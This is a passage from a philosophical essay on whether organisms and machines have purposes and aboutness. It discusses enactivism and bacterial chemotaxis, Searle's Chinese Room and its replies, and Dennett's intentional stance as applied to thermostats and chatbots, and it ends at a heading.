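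In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed adding *adaptivity*, the ability to register that conditions are deteriorating and respond in time. He added it because self-production is all or nothing. A system either keeps its organisation or loses it, and while it keeps it, nothing counts as going better or worse for the system. A plant shows adaptivity when it is losing water and closes the pores in its leaves before it wilts. An organism with adaptivity can be doing badly without being dead, and only then does it make sense to say that it treats one situation as worse than another.

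Di Paolo also defined precisely what it means for life to be *precarious*. A process is precarious if it would run down without the network of other processes that supports it, even when physical conditions are otherwise the same. When a cell is broken open, for example, its molecules drift apart, whereas a wheel taken out of a watch will last for decades.

Thompson combines these ideas in one sentence: "Living is sense-making in precarious conditions." In *sense-making*, an organism is open to its surroundings, treats conditions there as good or bad for its own survival, and moves or changes accordingly. Thompson thinks intentionality comes from sense-making. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) acknowledge that such additions extend Maturana and Varela's theory and may even depart from it.

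None of this fully answers Kant. Thompson follows Jonas in saying that "life can be known only by life", meaning that people recognise an organism as a being with concerns because they are such beings themselves. This may explain how we get the idea that organisms have concerns, but it is poor evidence that they do, since people also readily see intentions in a time-lapse film. Adaptivity is a better reply to Kant because biologists can test for it by damaging an organism or changing its surroundings and seeing whether it compensates.

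### A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient

Thompson's main example is a rod-shaped bacterium that swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When the flagella turn together they form a propeller, and the cell runs in a fairly straight line. When they fall out of step, it tumbles and then sets off in a new, random direction. The cell cannot choose a heading, but as it moves it can detect whether the concentration of sugar is rising or falling. It keeps going while the concentration rises and tumbles when it drops. Because runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it, the cell gradually gets closer. Bacteria of this kind can detect around fifty chemicals, and they swim away from some of them, such as acids and heavy metals.

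Thompson argues that nothing in the structure of sucrose makes it food, and that it is food only in relation to a cell that lives on it. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami make a similar point about glucose. They don't think its chemical properties can explain its status as an attractant. Even within the species *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, many wild strains can live on sucrose but the most widely used laboratory strain can't.

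One might object that petrol is likewise fuel only for an engine, and nobody thinks that engines make sense of petrol. The defender has to answer that a cell's existence is precarious, since a starving cell eventually falls apart, whereas an engine stays in one piece when its tank is empty.

The philosopher Donn Welton raised a different worry, that Thompson made organisms sound as if they created their own surroundings, when the sugar also pulls the cell along and changes it. Thompson agrees that the sugar does this, but he insists that the relation is unequal, because the cell can adjust its dealings with its surroundings to suit itself, as a gliding bird uses the wind, and the sugar can't.

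An experiment published by the biochemist Julius Adler in 1969 complicates the example. Adler put fine glass tubes filled with various chemicals into a suspension of *E. coli* and counted how many cells swam in. The cells gathered in tubes of some substances they could hardly digest and ignored some that they digested well. Mutants that had lost the ability to use the sugar galactose still swam towards it. Adler concluded that the cells detect the chemicals themselves through dedicated receptors, not through any benefit from digesting them.

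So the bacterium isn't registering that life is getting better. It is registering that certain molecules are reaching its receptors more often, which in the wild usually amounts to the same thing. Thompson's description of cells responding to conditions as improving or deteriorating is therefore too generous, at least for this behaviour. (Some other bacteria do steer largely by their own energy supply, so his description fits them better.)

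The theory can accommodate the finding. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem with some independence from the rest of the organism. If sensing is partly separate from metabolism, it should sometimes go wrong, much as saccharin tastes sweet to people without feeding them. The cell that swims towards a useless sugar also fails by the standard of its own survival. That looks like a primitive case of being wrong, which is one of the marks of aboutness.

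However, nothing the cell is currently doing makes the signal from its receptors mean "food here" instead of "galactose here". If the signal means food, that is presumably because responding to it helped the cell's ancestors eat, in which case evolutionary history explains what Thompson uses metabolism to explain. The cell's steering also resembles a thermostat's control of a room, which responds only to the air next to the thermostat. The difference is that a bacterium that keeps following useless signals starves, whereas a thermostat in a freezing room is usually undamaged.

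### From cells to brains and machines

It isn't obvious how a cell's purposes, if it has any, relate to thoughts about Paris. Fitch (2008), in *Nano-intentionality*, suggests a connection through the cells of the brain. A normal cell can rearrange its own structure in response to damage, the location of nutrients, or other events. Fitch calls this ability *nano-intentionality*, "a microscopic form of 'aboutness'". Neurons and most other cells in the body have it, but no existing computer or computer component does, so Fitch thinks it marks a clear difference between brains and present machines. The claim concerns eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and make up plants and animals, so it doesn't cover bacteria.

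Fitch has identified a real difference, but it is hard to see why the ability must be a building block for thought, as he claims. Liver cells have it too, and livers don't think. What a neuron contributes to a thought seems to depend mostly on how it affects other neurons. If a component could have the same effects without being able to repair itself, someone would need to explain what was missing from the thought. Fitch might answer that no such component could have quite the same effects, because neurons change their shape and connections as they learn. But that would be a claim about engineering, which engineers might one day prove wrong.

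López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, openly accept this. Their theory of agency starts from the fact that an organism makes and renews the structures that control its processes. A genome, for example, helps build the molecular machinery that reads it. They call a system *autonomous* if it renews itself in this way and *goal-directed* if its activity tends to keep it viable. It is an *agent* only when its own organisation also lets it adjust how it interacts with its environment according to what may happen next. Flames and hurricanes sustain themselves for a while but are not agents. Viruses are not autonomous because they need a host to renew them.

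The theory does not rule out systems made of metal or silicon. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the gap between organisms and machines as "an empirical and design claim", and they say that a synthetic, non-living system could be an agent if it renewed itself, had its own standards for doing well and acted in anticipation. This is a better position than one that ties purpose to living matter, since nobody has explained what carbon compounds would contribute apart from what they do. But it means the argument shows at most that only *self-producing* things have purposes of their own, and living things are the only good examples so far.

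### Whether bacteria get too much credit

Many philosophers think a theory is mistaken if it attributes cognition to bacteria. Fred Adams argued in 2018 that behaviour counts as cognitive only if it results from states with conceptual content, roughly the kind of content a belief has. In his view, bacteria and plants have no such states, and their behaviour is a hardwired response to stimulation.

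Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, agrees with Adams that cognition requires intentionality but thinks Adams sets the standard too high. Sims proposes a scale based on how far into the future an organism's states can reach. A bacterium, near the bottom, has states directed at conditions it is about to meet and must seek or avoid to survive, while a person, near the top, can think about things that are absent. Sims keeps the idea of cognition from becoming empty by excluding some of what organisms do from the scale. Part of his case is that cognitive scientists already study behaviour all along this range. That shows Adams's definition doesn't fit the whole field, but what researchers choose to study can't settle whether a bacterium's states are about anything.

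Thompson concedes more. In *Mind in Life* (2007) he described life as self-production plus cognition, and he admits that readers could take this to equate life with mind. He now says that all living is sense-making and that cognition is only one kind of it. On this view, a single cell makes sense of its surroundings, but it isn't cognitive if cognition means being directed at objects, things that can be encountered again from another side. This answers the complaint about bacteria, but it leaves much to explain about how sense-making could lead to what Brentano meant by intentionality.

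### Whether mattering to something is enough for meaning

Nearby sugar may matter a great deal to a cell even if no state of the cell stands for sugar. A lack of vitamin C matters to a sailor who has never heard of vitamins. So even if metabolism explains why some things are good or bad for an organism, it doesn't yet explain how the organism could represent them, correctly or incorrectly.

Some defenders agree. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), hold that simple creatures are directed at things around them without representing anything, and that representation begins with language and culture. This position is consistent, but its defenders must give up on explaining a thought about Pegasus by what happens in a cell. *The Intentional Nature of Self-Sustaining Systems* instead treats an organism as necessarily "about" the contexts it has had to embody to keep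 going. On that definition, a fish's fins would seem to be about water. But fins can't be mistaken about water, so this is a much weaker sense of "about".

The reverse question, whether something could represent the world even if nothing was good or bad for it, matters more for machines. If it could, a machine might lack purposes and still understand a good deal. Defenders of the biological argument usually reply that nothing can get the world wrong unless it has something at stake. But a bad map of Norway is wrong even though nothing is at stake for the map. The map's standard of correctness comes from the people who use it, and defenders of the argument would have to show that a machine could have a standard of its own only by staying alive.

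Human purposes are harder to explain on this view. A hunger striker knows that bread is food but refuses it for a cause. Thompson allows for this by arguing that new kinds of sense-making build on older ones, first through the nervous system and then through emotion and social life, so that a person can fail to flourish by losing a relationship. This is a plausible history of how people came to care about causes. But once a purpose can override survival, its content no longer comes from metabolism, so we need a separate reason to think that only something with a metabolism could have it.

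The argument is therefore much stronger about purposes than about understanding. It clearly explains why a torpedo's goal belongs to someone else, which the cyberneticists never did. But it doesn't show that a thing without its own goals understands nothing.

### The five cases on this view

The hammer neither makes nor mends itself, and a cracked handle is a problem only for whoever wants to hammer.

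Rosenblueth and colleagues would have to call the thermostat purposeful, while Jonas would say that it serves a purpose but has none of its own. The biological argument supports Jonas, because a cold room doesn't threaten the thermostat.

This view raises the status of the bean plant most. Plessner treated its "seeking a support" as close to a figure of speech, but Thompson holds that a bean makes sense of its surroundings, in his full sense of the term, because it produces itself and adjusts to threats. Climbing brings the bean into the light it needs, which is good for it even if no gardener cares. Whether the shoot moves flexibly enough to count as aiming at the pole is a separate question for experiments.

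On every version of the argument, a bonobo has purposes, and its nervous system allows it to perceive and feel in ways that no plant can. But a bonobo can also grasp pretence, and what an imaginary drink means in a game can't come directly from the ape's metabolism, because the drink doesn't quench thirst.

A chatbot can explain why people eat bread, but a bread shortage couldn't harm it. Using it doesn't wear out its stored numbers, and technicians replace the machines that run it. This is still true if it can book train tickets. Fitch, Thompson, and López-Díaz and Gershenson would all deny that present systems like this have purposes of their own, though the last two would change their minds about a machine that really had to keep itself going. Whether a chatbot understands what it writes about bread remains open, because the argument from metabolism doesn't show that understanding requires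 having something at stake.

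## Searle's view that machines borrow their meaning from people

The argument from metabolism does not settle whether a chatbot can understand what it writes about bread. The American philosopher John Searle thought it could not. He held that running a program is never enough to give a machine understanding, and that any meaning in its output comes from the people who build and use the machine.

### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

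In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares three sentences about thirst. A person who truthfully says "I am thirsty" has a feeling that includes a desire to drink. "My lawn is thirsty" means only that the lawn is short of water, a condition in which a person would be thirsty. The statement that the French words *j'ai grand soif* mean "I am very thirsty" is literal, but the words might have meant something else, or nothing, if French speakers had used them differently.

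The thirsty person has original intentionality, which Searle calls "intrinsic", and the French sentence has derived intentionality. (Dennett rejects this contrast because he thinks human intentionality is derived too.) The lawn has neither. Searle says it has *as-if* intentionality, which is not a kind of intentionality. Thompson would point out that drought is bad for the lawn whether or not anyone cares. Searle could agree, since he denies only that the lawn has a mental state about water.

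People often talk about tools in this as-if way. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gives the examples of a door that "knows when to open" because of its photoelectric cell and a thermostat that "perceives" changes in temperature. He thinks such talk comes naturally because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". The door does what a doorman would do for us, so we describe it as we would a doorman, but this doesn't show that the door knows anything.

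The computer scientist John McCarthy meant such talk literally, and wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle answered that beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and that a "hunk of metal on the wall" isn't a candidate for any of this. He admitted that he was asserting the point without arguing for it, but by 1992 he had an argument. If acting as though you had a goal were enough to have one, a falling stone would want to reach the centre of the earth, and everything in the universe would have a mind. This refutes the view that every as-if description is literally true. It is less effective against someone who accepts such a description only when it helps to predict what a thing will do, because the law of falling bodies predicts the stone's fall just as well without giving the stone a wish.

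### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could also answer such questions, and some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

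Searle tested this claim by imagining that he did the program's work himself. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are questions about a story, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, and to the people outside those answers look equally good, but he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

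The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* includes a later version that Searle derived from axioms. In outline, it has three premises:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something.
3. Form by itself is not enough for content.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind. Nearly all the dispute is about the third premise, which the Chinese room thought experiment is meant to support.

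Searle's conclusion, which is narrower than many readers suppose, is that a program is never what *makes* something understand. He can't hold that whatever runs a program lacks understanding, because he accepts that people can think and that, under some description, they also carry out any number of programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also describes a broader conclusion, that minds must result from biological processes. The three premises don't establish this, so Searle needed a further claim about brains.

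### The causal powers of brains

Searle also claimed that brains cause intentionality through their chemistry and structure, much as green plants carry out photosynthesis through theirs. Anything else that produced intentionality would need causal powers equal to the brain's. He thought a machine could obviously think, since we are such machines, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. Martians might also have intentionality, even if their brains were made of something else. He considered whether another chemistry can produce intentionality an empirical question, not one settled by definition.

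But Searle never said which powers matter, and the comparison with photosynthesis shows why this is a problem. Chemists can test whether an unfamiliar process makes sugar from light, water and carbon dioxide, because they can measure the sugar. Nobody has a comparable test for understanding. Behaviour can't serve as the test, since Searle thinks a system could behave perfectly and understand nothing.

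In 1992 Searle suggested how neuroscientists might make progress on the related question of consciousness. Suppose they found a condition in the brain, x, such that people lost consciousness whenever x was removed and regained it when x came back. If snakes had x and mites didn't, we could reasonably conclude that snakes are conscious and that mites respond automatically. This is a sensible way to compare animals with nervous systems, but it wouldn't help with a machine that lacked x because, as Searle acknowledged, such evidence shows what is sufficient for a mind, not what is necessary.

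### The systems reply

Critics at Berkeley agreed that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. But they said he is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system does understand. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, yet he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that nothing in the system would either.

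That last step doesn't follow, because the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the procedure he carries out involves any understanding. Similarly, a weak chess player could, in principle, memorise a strong chess program and work through it in his head. He would beat his friends without seeing why his moves were good. How well he plays would depend on whether the question was about the player or the procedure he was carrying out.

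The example is also misleading about how much work is involved. A language model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers typically performs about two hundred billion steps of arithmetic for each token. A person doing one step a second would need more than six thousand years to produce one token. Probably no one has reliable intuitions about whether a process on that scale understands anything.

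Still, the systems reply gives no reason to think that the system understands. Searle was right that its defenders can't point to the system's good answers as proof, since he was asking whether good answers are enough for understanding, so the dispute is closer to a draw than either side admits.

He also warned that the reply would imply that his stomach is intelligent, because at some level of description a stomach processes information too. Defenders can say that stomachs don't answer questions, but Searle replied that the Chinese symbols are answers only for the people outside who can read them. He later built a more ambitious argument on this idea.

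### The robot reply

Perhaps the room lacks understanding because it is cut off from the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents Stevan Harnad's 1990 version of this worry and says that opinion on whether language models understand remains "deeply divided". In Harnad's version, a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Researchers at Yale had already proposed a remedy to Searle, which was to put the computer inside a robot that could see through a camera, walk about and hammer nails.

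Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he knows none of this and still only matches shapes. He added that people who appeal to the robot give up the claim he was attacking, because they accept that understanding takes more than handling symbols.

Searle is right that the robot reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, but this doesn't refute the reply. Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that a symbol might be about trees because trees cause it in the right way, whether or not the man who passes it along knows anything about trees. The optic nerve likewise carries signals about trees without any knowledge of them. Searle's answer therefore doesn't defeat the robot reply as an account of aboutness. Defenders of the reply still have to say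 which causal links count, since a thermostat responds to the heat of a nearby lamp as well as to the temperature of the room.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, side with Searle for a reason closer to Thompson's. They call ordinary robots "tin-can" robots, because nothing that happens matters to the robot's existence. Nasuto and colleagues had earlier built a mobile robot controlled by living rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but the system showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because people who think only the organisation of neurons matters wouldn't expect a small culture in a dish to understand anything either.

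### The brain simulator reply

Other critics proposed a program that reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. They argued that if the speaker understands Chinese, the program must too. Searle replied by imagining the man in the room operating a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man opens and closes valves according to the rules until Chinese answers come out. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states, just as a simulated fire doesn't burn anything down.

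But a simulated calculator really does add. Whether a simulated brain understands depends on whether understanding is more like burning or more like adding, and the water-pipe example doesn't settle that. Water pipes seem an absurd thing to make a mind from, but brain cells might seem just as absurd to someone who had never heard of brains.

In a reply to Searle's paper, John Haugeland questioned the claim that understanding depends on the brain's causal powers. He imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons can no longer stimulate one another. A tiny, very fast demon stimulates them instead, always at the right moment, and the speaker talks as before. Searle answered that the neurons would still have the right causal powers and would only be getting some help. He would then need to explain how much help neurons can get before the understanding is lost. His critics, meanwhile, haven't shown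 that the pattern of firing is the part of the brain's activity that matters. Haugeland's reply shows how little Searle had said about causal powers, though it doesn't prove that a simulated brain would understand.

### Whether anything computes by itself

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that a computer at least handles symbols. In 1992 he withdrew that assumption. He argued that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1 or a 0, so a machine computes only relative to somebody who treats its states as symbols. He suggested that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them would match the steps of WordStar, a word processor. He accepted that a stricter definition of computing might exclude the wall, but he thought that whether something is a symbol would still depend on how people use it, as it does with chairs. If that is right, computation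 can't explain minds, because nothing computes unless there is already a mind to treat its states as symbols.

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has developed this into an argument about consciousness in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He starts from the standard account of what it is to run a program. A physical system passes from state *p* to state *p′*, while the program passes from step *A* to step *A′*. The system runs the program if a mapping *f* matches them up, so that *f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p′*) = *A′*. Lerchner argues that this mapping has to come from somebody, whom he calls the *mapmaker*. A transistor may settle at a steady voltage without help, but the mapmaker has to decide that 2.0 and 2.1 volts count as the same symbol.

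Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Read with one key, the sequence is a melody. Read with others, it is the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. Nothing in the voltages favours one reading over another. Lerchner adds that a mapmaker needs concepts, and that concepts come from experience. He concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and can't produce it. Like Searle, he doesn't restrict minds to living things. He says that if an artificial system were conscious, it would be because of its physical make-up, not its program.

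Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that labels depend on interpreters but deny that computation consists of labels. Once engineers have built a circuit, swapping the names 1 and 0 throughout doesn't change whether a certain voltage opens the next gate. But a description of the circuit's causes, unlike a label, can be wrong about the machine. If it includes a connection that the circuit lacks, it will predict effects that don't occur when an engineer changes a voltage. The melody example also concerns only a single run, whereas a working computer, unlike a recording that replays the same voltages, would have done something different if one of its states had been different.

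Bishop and Nasuto would object, as they do in discussing similar accounts, that saying two different machines perform the same computation still ignores some of their physical differences, and that somebody has to choose which ones to ignore. That is true, but biologists also ignore differences when they class many organs as hearts, and hearts pumped blood before there were any biologists. Ma and Kanai have the better case here. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues instead that even if every physical system implements every computation, saying that a system implements a particular one need not be trivial once the context fixes a way of regarding the system. Searle could accept much of that, since it still makes computation relative to a way of regarding things.

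### What this means for aboutness

Ma and Kanai's defence doesn't by itself show that a machine's states have any meaning. An organisation that stays the same however people relabel it can't determine whether the voltages stand for notes or share prices. That must depend on something else, perhaps users' decisions, as Searle thinks, or perhaps the device's connections with a piano or a stock exchange.

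Lerchner concedes more on this point than Searle did. He grants that sensors and limbs can link a robot's symbols to things outside it, which solves the problem of reference, but he denies that they give the robot any experience. On his view, a machine could refer to bread and feel nothing. Whether such a machine would have original intentionality depends on whether intentionality requires consciousness. Searle thought that we can fully understand intentionality only through its relation to consciousness, and Lerchner holds that nothing can have the concept of red without having experienced red. But people born blind can reason about red things, and no particular experience seems to go with the concept of a prime number.

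Lerchner's account of the mapmaker also has a gap. He says that an organism's metabolism, rather than any choice it makes, determines how it divides up its surroundings. So at least one kind of physical system draws its own distinctions without an outside interpreter. To show that no computer could do so, he relies on the claim that experience comes from a particular physical make-up, but the melody example doesn't support that claim.

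### How Searle would classify the five cases

A hammer is simply an extension of the carpenter's purposes.

A thermostat can fall under two of Searle's categories. The number on its dial has derived intentionality, because people use it to stand for a temperature. When people say that the thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, they describe it as if it had a mind, which Searle calls as-if intentionality.

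Searle would also say that the bean only behaves as if it were looking for a pole. He discusses the similar case of leaves that turn towards the sun. A growth hormone called auxin makes them turn, and plants that turned were more likely to survive, but Searle denies that the plant turns *in order to* survive. This explanation doesn't yet separate plants from animals, because a hormone called angiotensin helps to make people thirsty, and thirst has survival value too. For Searle, the difference is that some very complex nervous systems cause consciousness, and a bean has no nerve cells.

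Searle credits apes, monkeys and dogs with original intentionality because we can't make sense of their behavior without it, and because their eyes, ears and skin are much like ours and we assume that similar causes have similar effects. He takes these two reasons together, and bonobos easily satisfy both. He said he had no idea whether fleas, grasshoppers, crabs and snails were conscious, and he left the question to neurophysiologists. By the same standard, his verdict on plants is a claim about what causes minds, and evidence could count against it.

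For Searle, a chatbot's sentences have derived intentionality because they belong to languages that people use, and talk of what the chatbot wants attributes only as-if intentionality to it. He would treat a chatbot that books train tickets the same way he treats the robot, because the railway's reply reaches it as more symbols. He held that a computer has no understanding at all, not even the partial kind he had of German. He allowed that we would reasonably credit a lifelike robot with a mind until we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. Yet by his own account people carry out programs too, and a complete neurophysiology might account for everything they do. We therefore can't conclude that a chatbot understands nothing just because it runs a program. Searle would also have to show that its hardware lacks the brain's causal powers, and he never identified those powers.

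## Dennett's view that thermostats, animals and people differ in degree

Daniel Dennett thought that no special power separates a brain from a computer. In his view, something has beliefs if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behavior by assuming that it has them. People meet this condition extremely well, mice quite well and thermostats barely. Unlike Heidegger and Searle, Dennett therefore saw these differences as ones of degree rather than kind.

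### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett asks how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. One way is to take the *physical stance* and use the laws of nature to work out what will happen in the circuits. That would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. People mostly take this stance when something breaks down, for example to predict that a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

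Someone taking the *design stance* ignores what the machine is made of and assumes it will work as its makers intended. People expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour they set without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. A chess player could likewise follow the computer's program step by step, but by 1971 the best programs were too complex for even their own designers to do this.

That leaves the *intentional stance*. The player assumes that the computer will make the best move it can, given the rules, the aim of winning and the position on the board. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the general recipe:

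1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

This method usually gives a short list of likely actions. In a typical chess position many moves are legal, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable. The method also works for animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict that it will go toward the cheese, even if they know nothing about maze experiments.

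Dennett's claims for the stance grew stronger over time. In 1971 he wrote that his definition did not imply that chess computers really have beliefs, only that one can predict their behaviour by ascribing beliefs to them. Ten years later he held that anything whose behaviour one can predict reliably and in abundance with the stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". The later claim needs more defence, because ascribing beliefs to something can be useful even if it has none.

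### Adding to a thermostat

Dennett first credits the thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then admits that even this is too many, because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specifically about temperature.

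Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. Engineers give it an eye that can recognise people shivering, an ear so occupants can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt. Eventually nobody can think of anywhere it would work except a building that needs heating, and Dennett says it then has beliefs about heat.

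Dennett gives a good account of how a state's meaning could become more definite by degrees. It doesn't prove that the first device and the last don't differ in kind, because gradual change can produce a difference in kind, as when water warms by degrees and then boils. But anyone who believes in such a difference has to explain which addition made it and why.

### When a pattern is real

Astrologers also predict what people will do, but predicting doesn't make the stars influence anyone. To explain why beliefs are different, Dennett uses a test from information theory in *Real Patterns* (1991). Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone has found it.

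His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Suppose every row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, except that a printing error has flipped nine dots in the picture. One could then send the rule and the exceptions instead. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 positions, which is enough to locate any dot, so the nine exceptions take 90 bits. If the rule takes 60 bits, the whole message takes 150. The stripes are a real pattern because this message is shorter than the full listing.

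If the fault flips ninety dots, giving their positions one by one takes 900 bits, and the rule makes the message longer than the listing. The sender and receiver can shorten the message by agreeing on a numbering of all the possible sets of ninety dots. The sender then transmits only the number of the right set, which takes about 418 bits. The rule brings the total to about 478, so the stripes are still real. If the fault flips half the dots at random, the number of the set alone takes about 895 bits and the rule pushes the total past 900, so the stripes have disappeared even though the same program printed them.

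Descriptions in terms of belief can save far more than this. Suppose someone hears Mrs Gardner say on the telephone, "You're coming home early?", and then ask the caller to bring wine because the boss is coming to dinner. The listener can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick had asked whether people would still count as believers to Martians who could calculate the path of every particle. Dennett replied that such Martians could predict the car's arrival but would miss something real if they didn't see that many other routes and movements would have led to the same dinner.

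The listener's prediction leaves out many details, however, and the number of bits alone doesn't settle which details a description may omit. Dennett accepts that this depends partly on what people need the description for. He imagines two observers who credit a woman called Ella with somewhat different beliefs and desires. Each is right most of the time and treats a few of her actions as noise, but they disagree about which ones. Dennett holds that if neither observer does better in the long run, there is no further fact about what Ella really believes. Astrology fails a simpler test, because nobody has ever got rich by betting on its patterns.

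### A coin machine and a robot bodyguard

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett uses two stories to argue that the states of a machine and the thoughts of a person get their meaning in the same way. In the first, the coin tester from an American drinks machine is moved to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas, minted between 1966 and 1984, were struck from the same stock as American quarters, and standard machines cannot tell the two apart. If a Panamanian drinks company chooses the tester to accept quarter-balboas, the state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a fake, though nothing inside the machine has changed.

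Searle and Jerry Fodor would agree, because they think that a drinks machine has only borrowed meaning. Dennett aims his second story at their view of people. In it, someone who wants to see the year 2401 has to spend the centuries asleep in a capsule, and builds a giant robot to carry and protect it. The robot must find energy, avoid dangers and make its own plans, since its owner can't be woken to help. Other sleepers have robots too, so it may have to bargain or form alliances with them. It may even take up projects that its owner would have hated.

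Searle holds that the robot's thoughts are derived, not its own, because it exists only to serve its owner. Dennett replies that, by that reasoning, human thoughts are derived too, because organisms also came into existence to preserve something else. Richard Dawkins describes them as "survival machines" that evolved because they helped their genes to last. Genes didn't plan anything, so Dennett traces human intentionality to natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing.

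The story is more persuasive about the robot than about people. A shopping list has derived intentionality because its meaning depends on people who understand it. Human thoughts can't derive their meaning from natural selection in this way, because natural selection understands nothing. The robot doesn't seem to depend on its owner in this way either. If the owner died in the capsule and the robot kept looking for fuel, its map of fuel depots would still guide it well or badly. The story therefore gives a good reason to doubt that manufactured things can have only derived intentionality, even if "derived" is the wrong word for human thought.

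Jonathan Bennett, who agrees with much of Dennett's work, objects in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that we can have good reason to credit an animal with thoughts and wants without assuming anything about how it came to be that way. People did this for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection, and he argues that they were justified by how the animals dealt with their surroundings. He accepts that intentionality and evolution are connected, but not in the way Dennett argues. Bennett's position would make Dennett's main view simpler, since its method of prediction would need no support from biology.

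### From chess computers to chatbots

If we assume that a chatbot knows the capital of Spain and is trying to help, we can predict that it will answer "Madrid" when asked, even though nobody could predict this by doing the arithmetic inside it.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take this kind of observation furthest in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They begin with everyday descriptions of what chatbots do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and argue that these are literally true. They then connect these abilities to other mental capacities, arguing that answering a question is a sign of knowledge, knowing something involves believing it, and acting involves intending. They conclude that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, intentions and understanding, and they leave consciousness out of the argument. They treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, whereas Dennett defines a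 mind by it.

Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on what "answering" means. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, accept that a chatbot's sentence about Madrid is meaningful and true, but they argue that this doesn't require the chatbot to have beliefs or intentions. A critic could therefore agree that chatbots answer questions, in the sense of producing meaningful and true sentences, but deny that the answers show knowledge. Cappelen and Dever's argument requires the answers to be flexible and reliable enough that knowledge is the best explanation for them.

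In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more modest view by replying to two common arguments against it. The first is that a system that fails on small variations of a task never had the ability. They reply that a failure can have other causes. Language models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" partly because they receive words in chunks, not letter by letter. People make comparable slips. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer without noticing that it was Noah.

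The other argument is that a language model only predicts the next word. But a system might have to reason to predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Grzankowski and colleagues compare the argument to saying that a person's neurons are only firing, which is true but doesn't show that the person has no beliefs. They also point out that "it predicts the next word" fits any output, so no one can use it to work out which problems a model will solve.

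They conclude that people may cautiously credit language models with knowledge, beliefs and desires, on an undemanding account of these states, but should be much more careful about consciousness. They grant that training on human descriptions of experience could fully explain why a model says it has experiences. This doesn't undermine the case for belief in the same way, because that case rests on what a system does with information, not on its saying "I believe".

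The replies from Grzankowski and colleagues succeed against anyone who thinks a single mistake, or a description of the training, settles the matter, but they do less to support the positive case. One undemanding account they discuss requires an inner state that has content and causes behaviour as beliefs do, and researchers would have to look inside a model to find out whether it has such states. Grzankowski and colleagues also give some weight to how many people talk about chatbots as if they had minds. That is weak evidence, since people confided in ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned their own words into questions.

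### Block's machine

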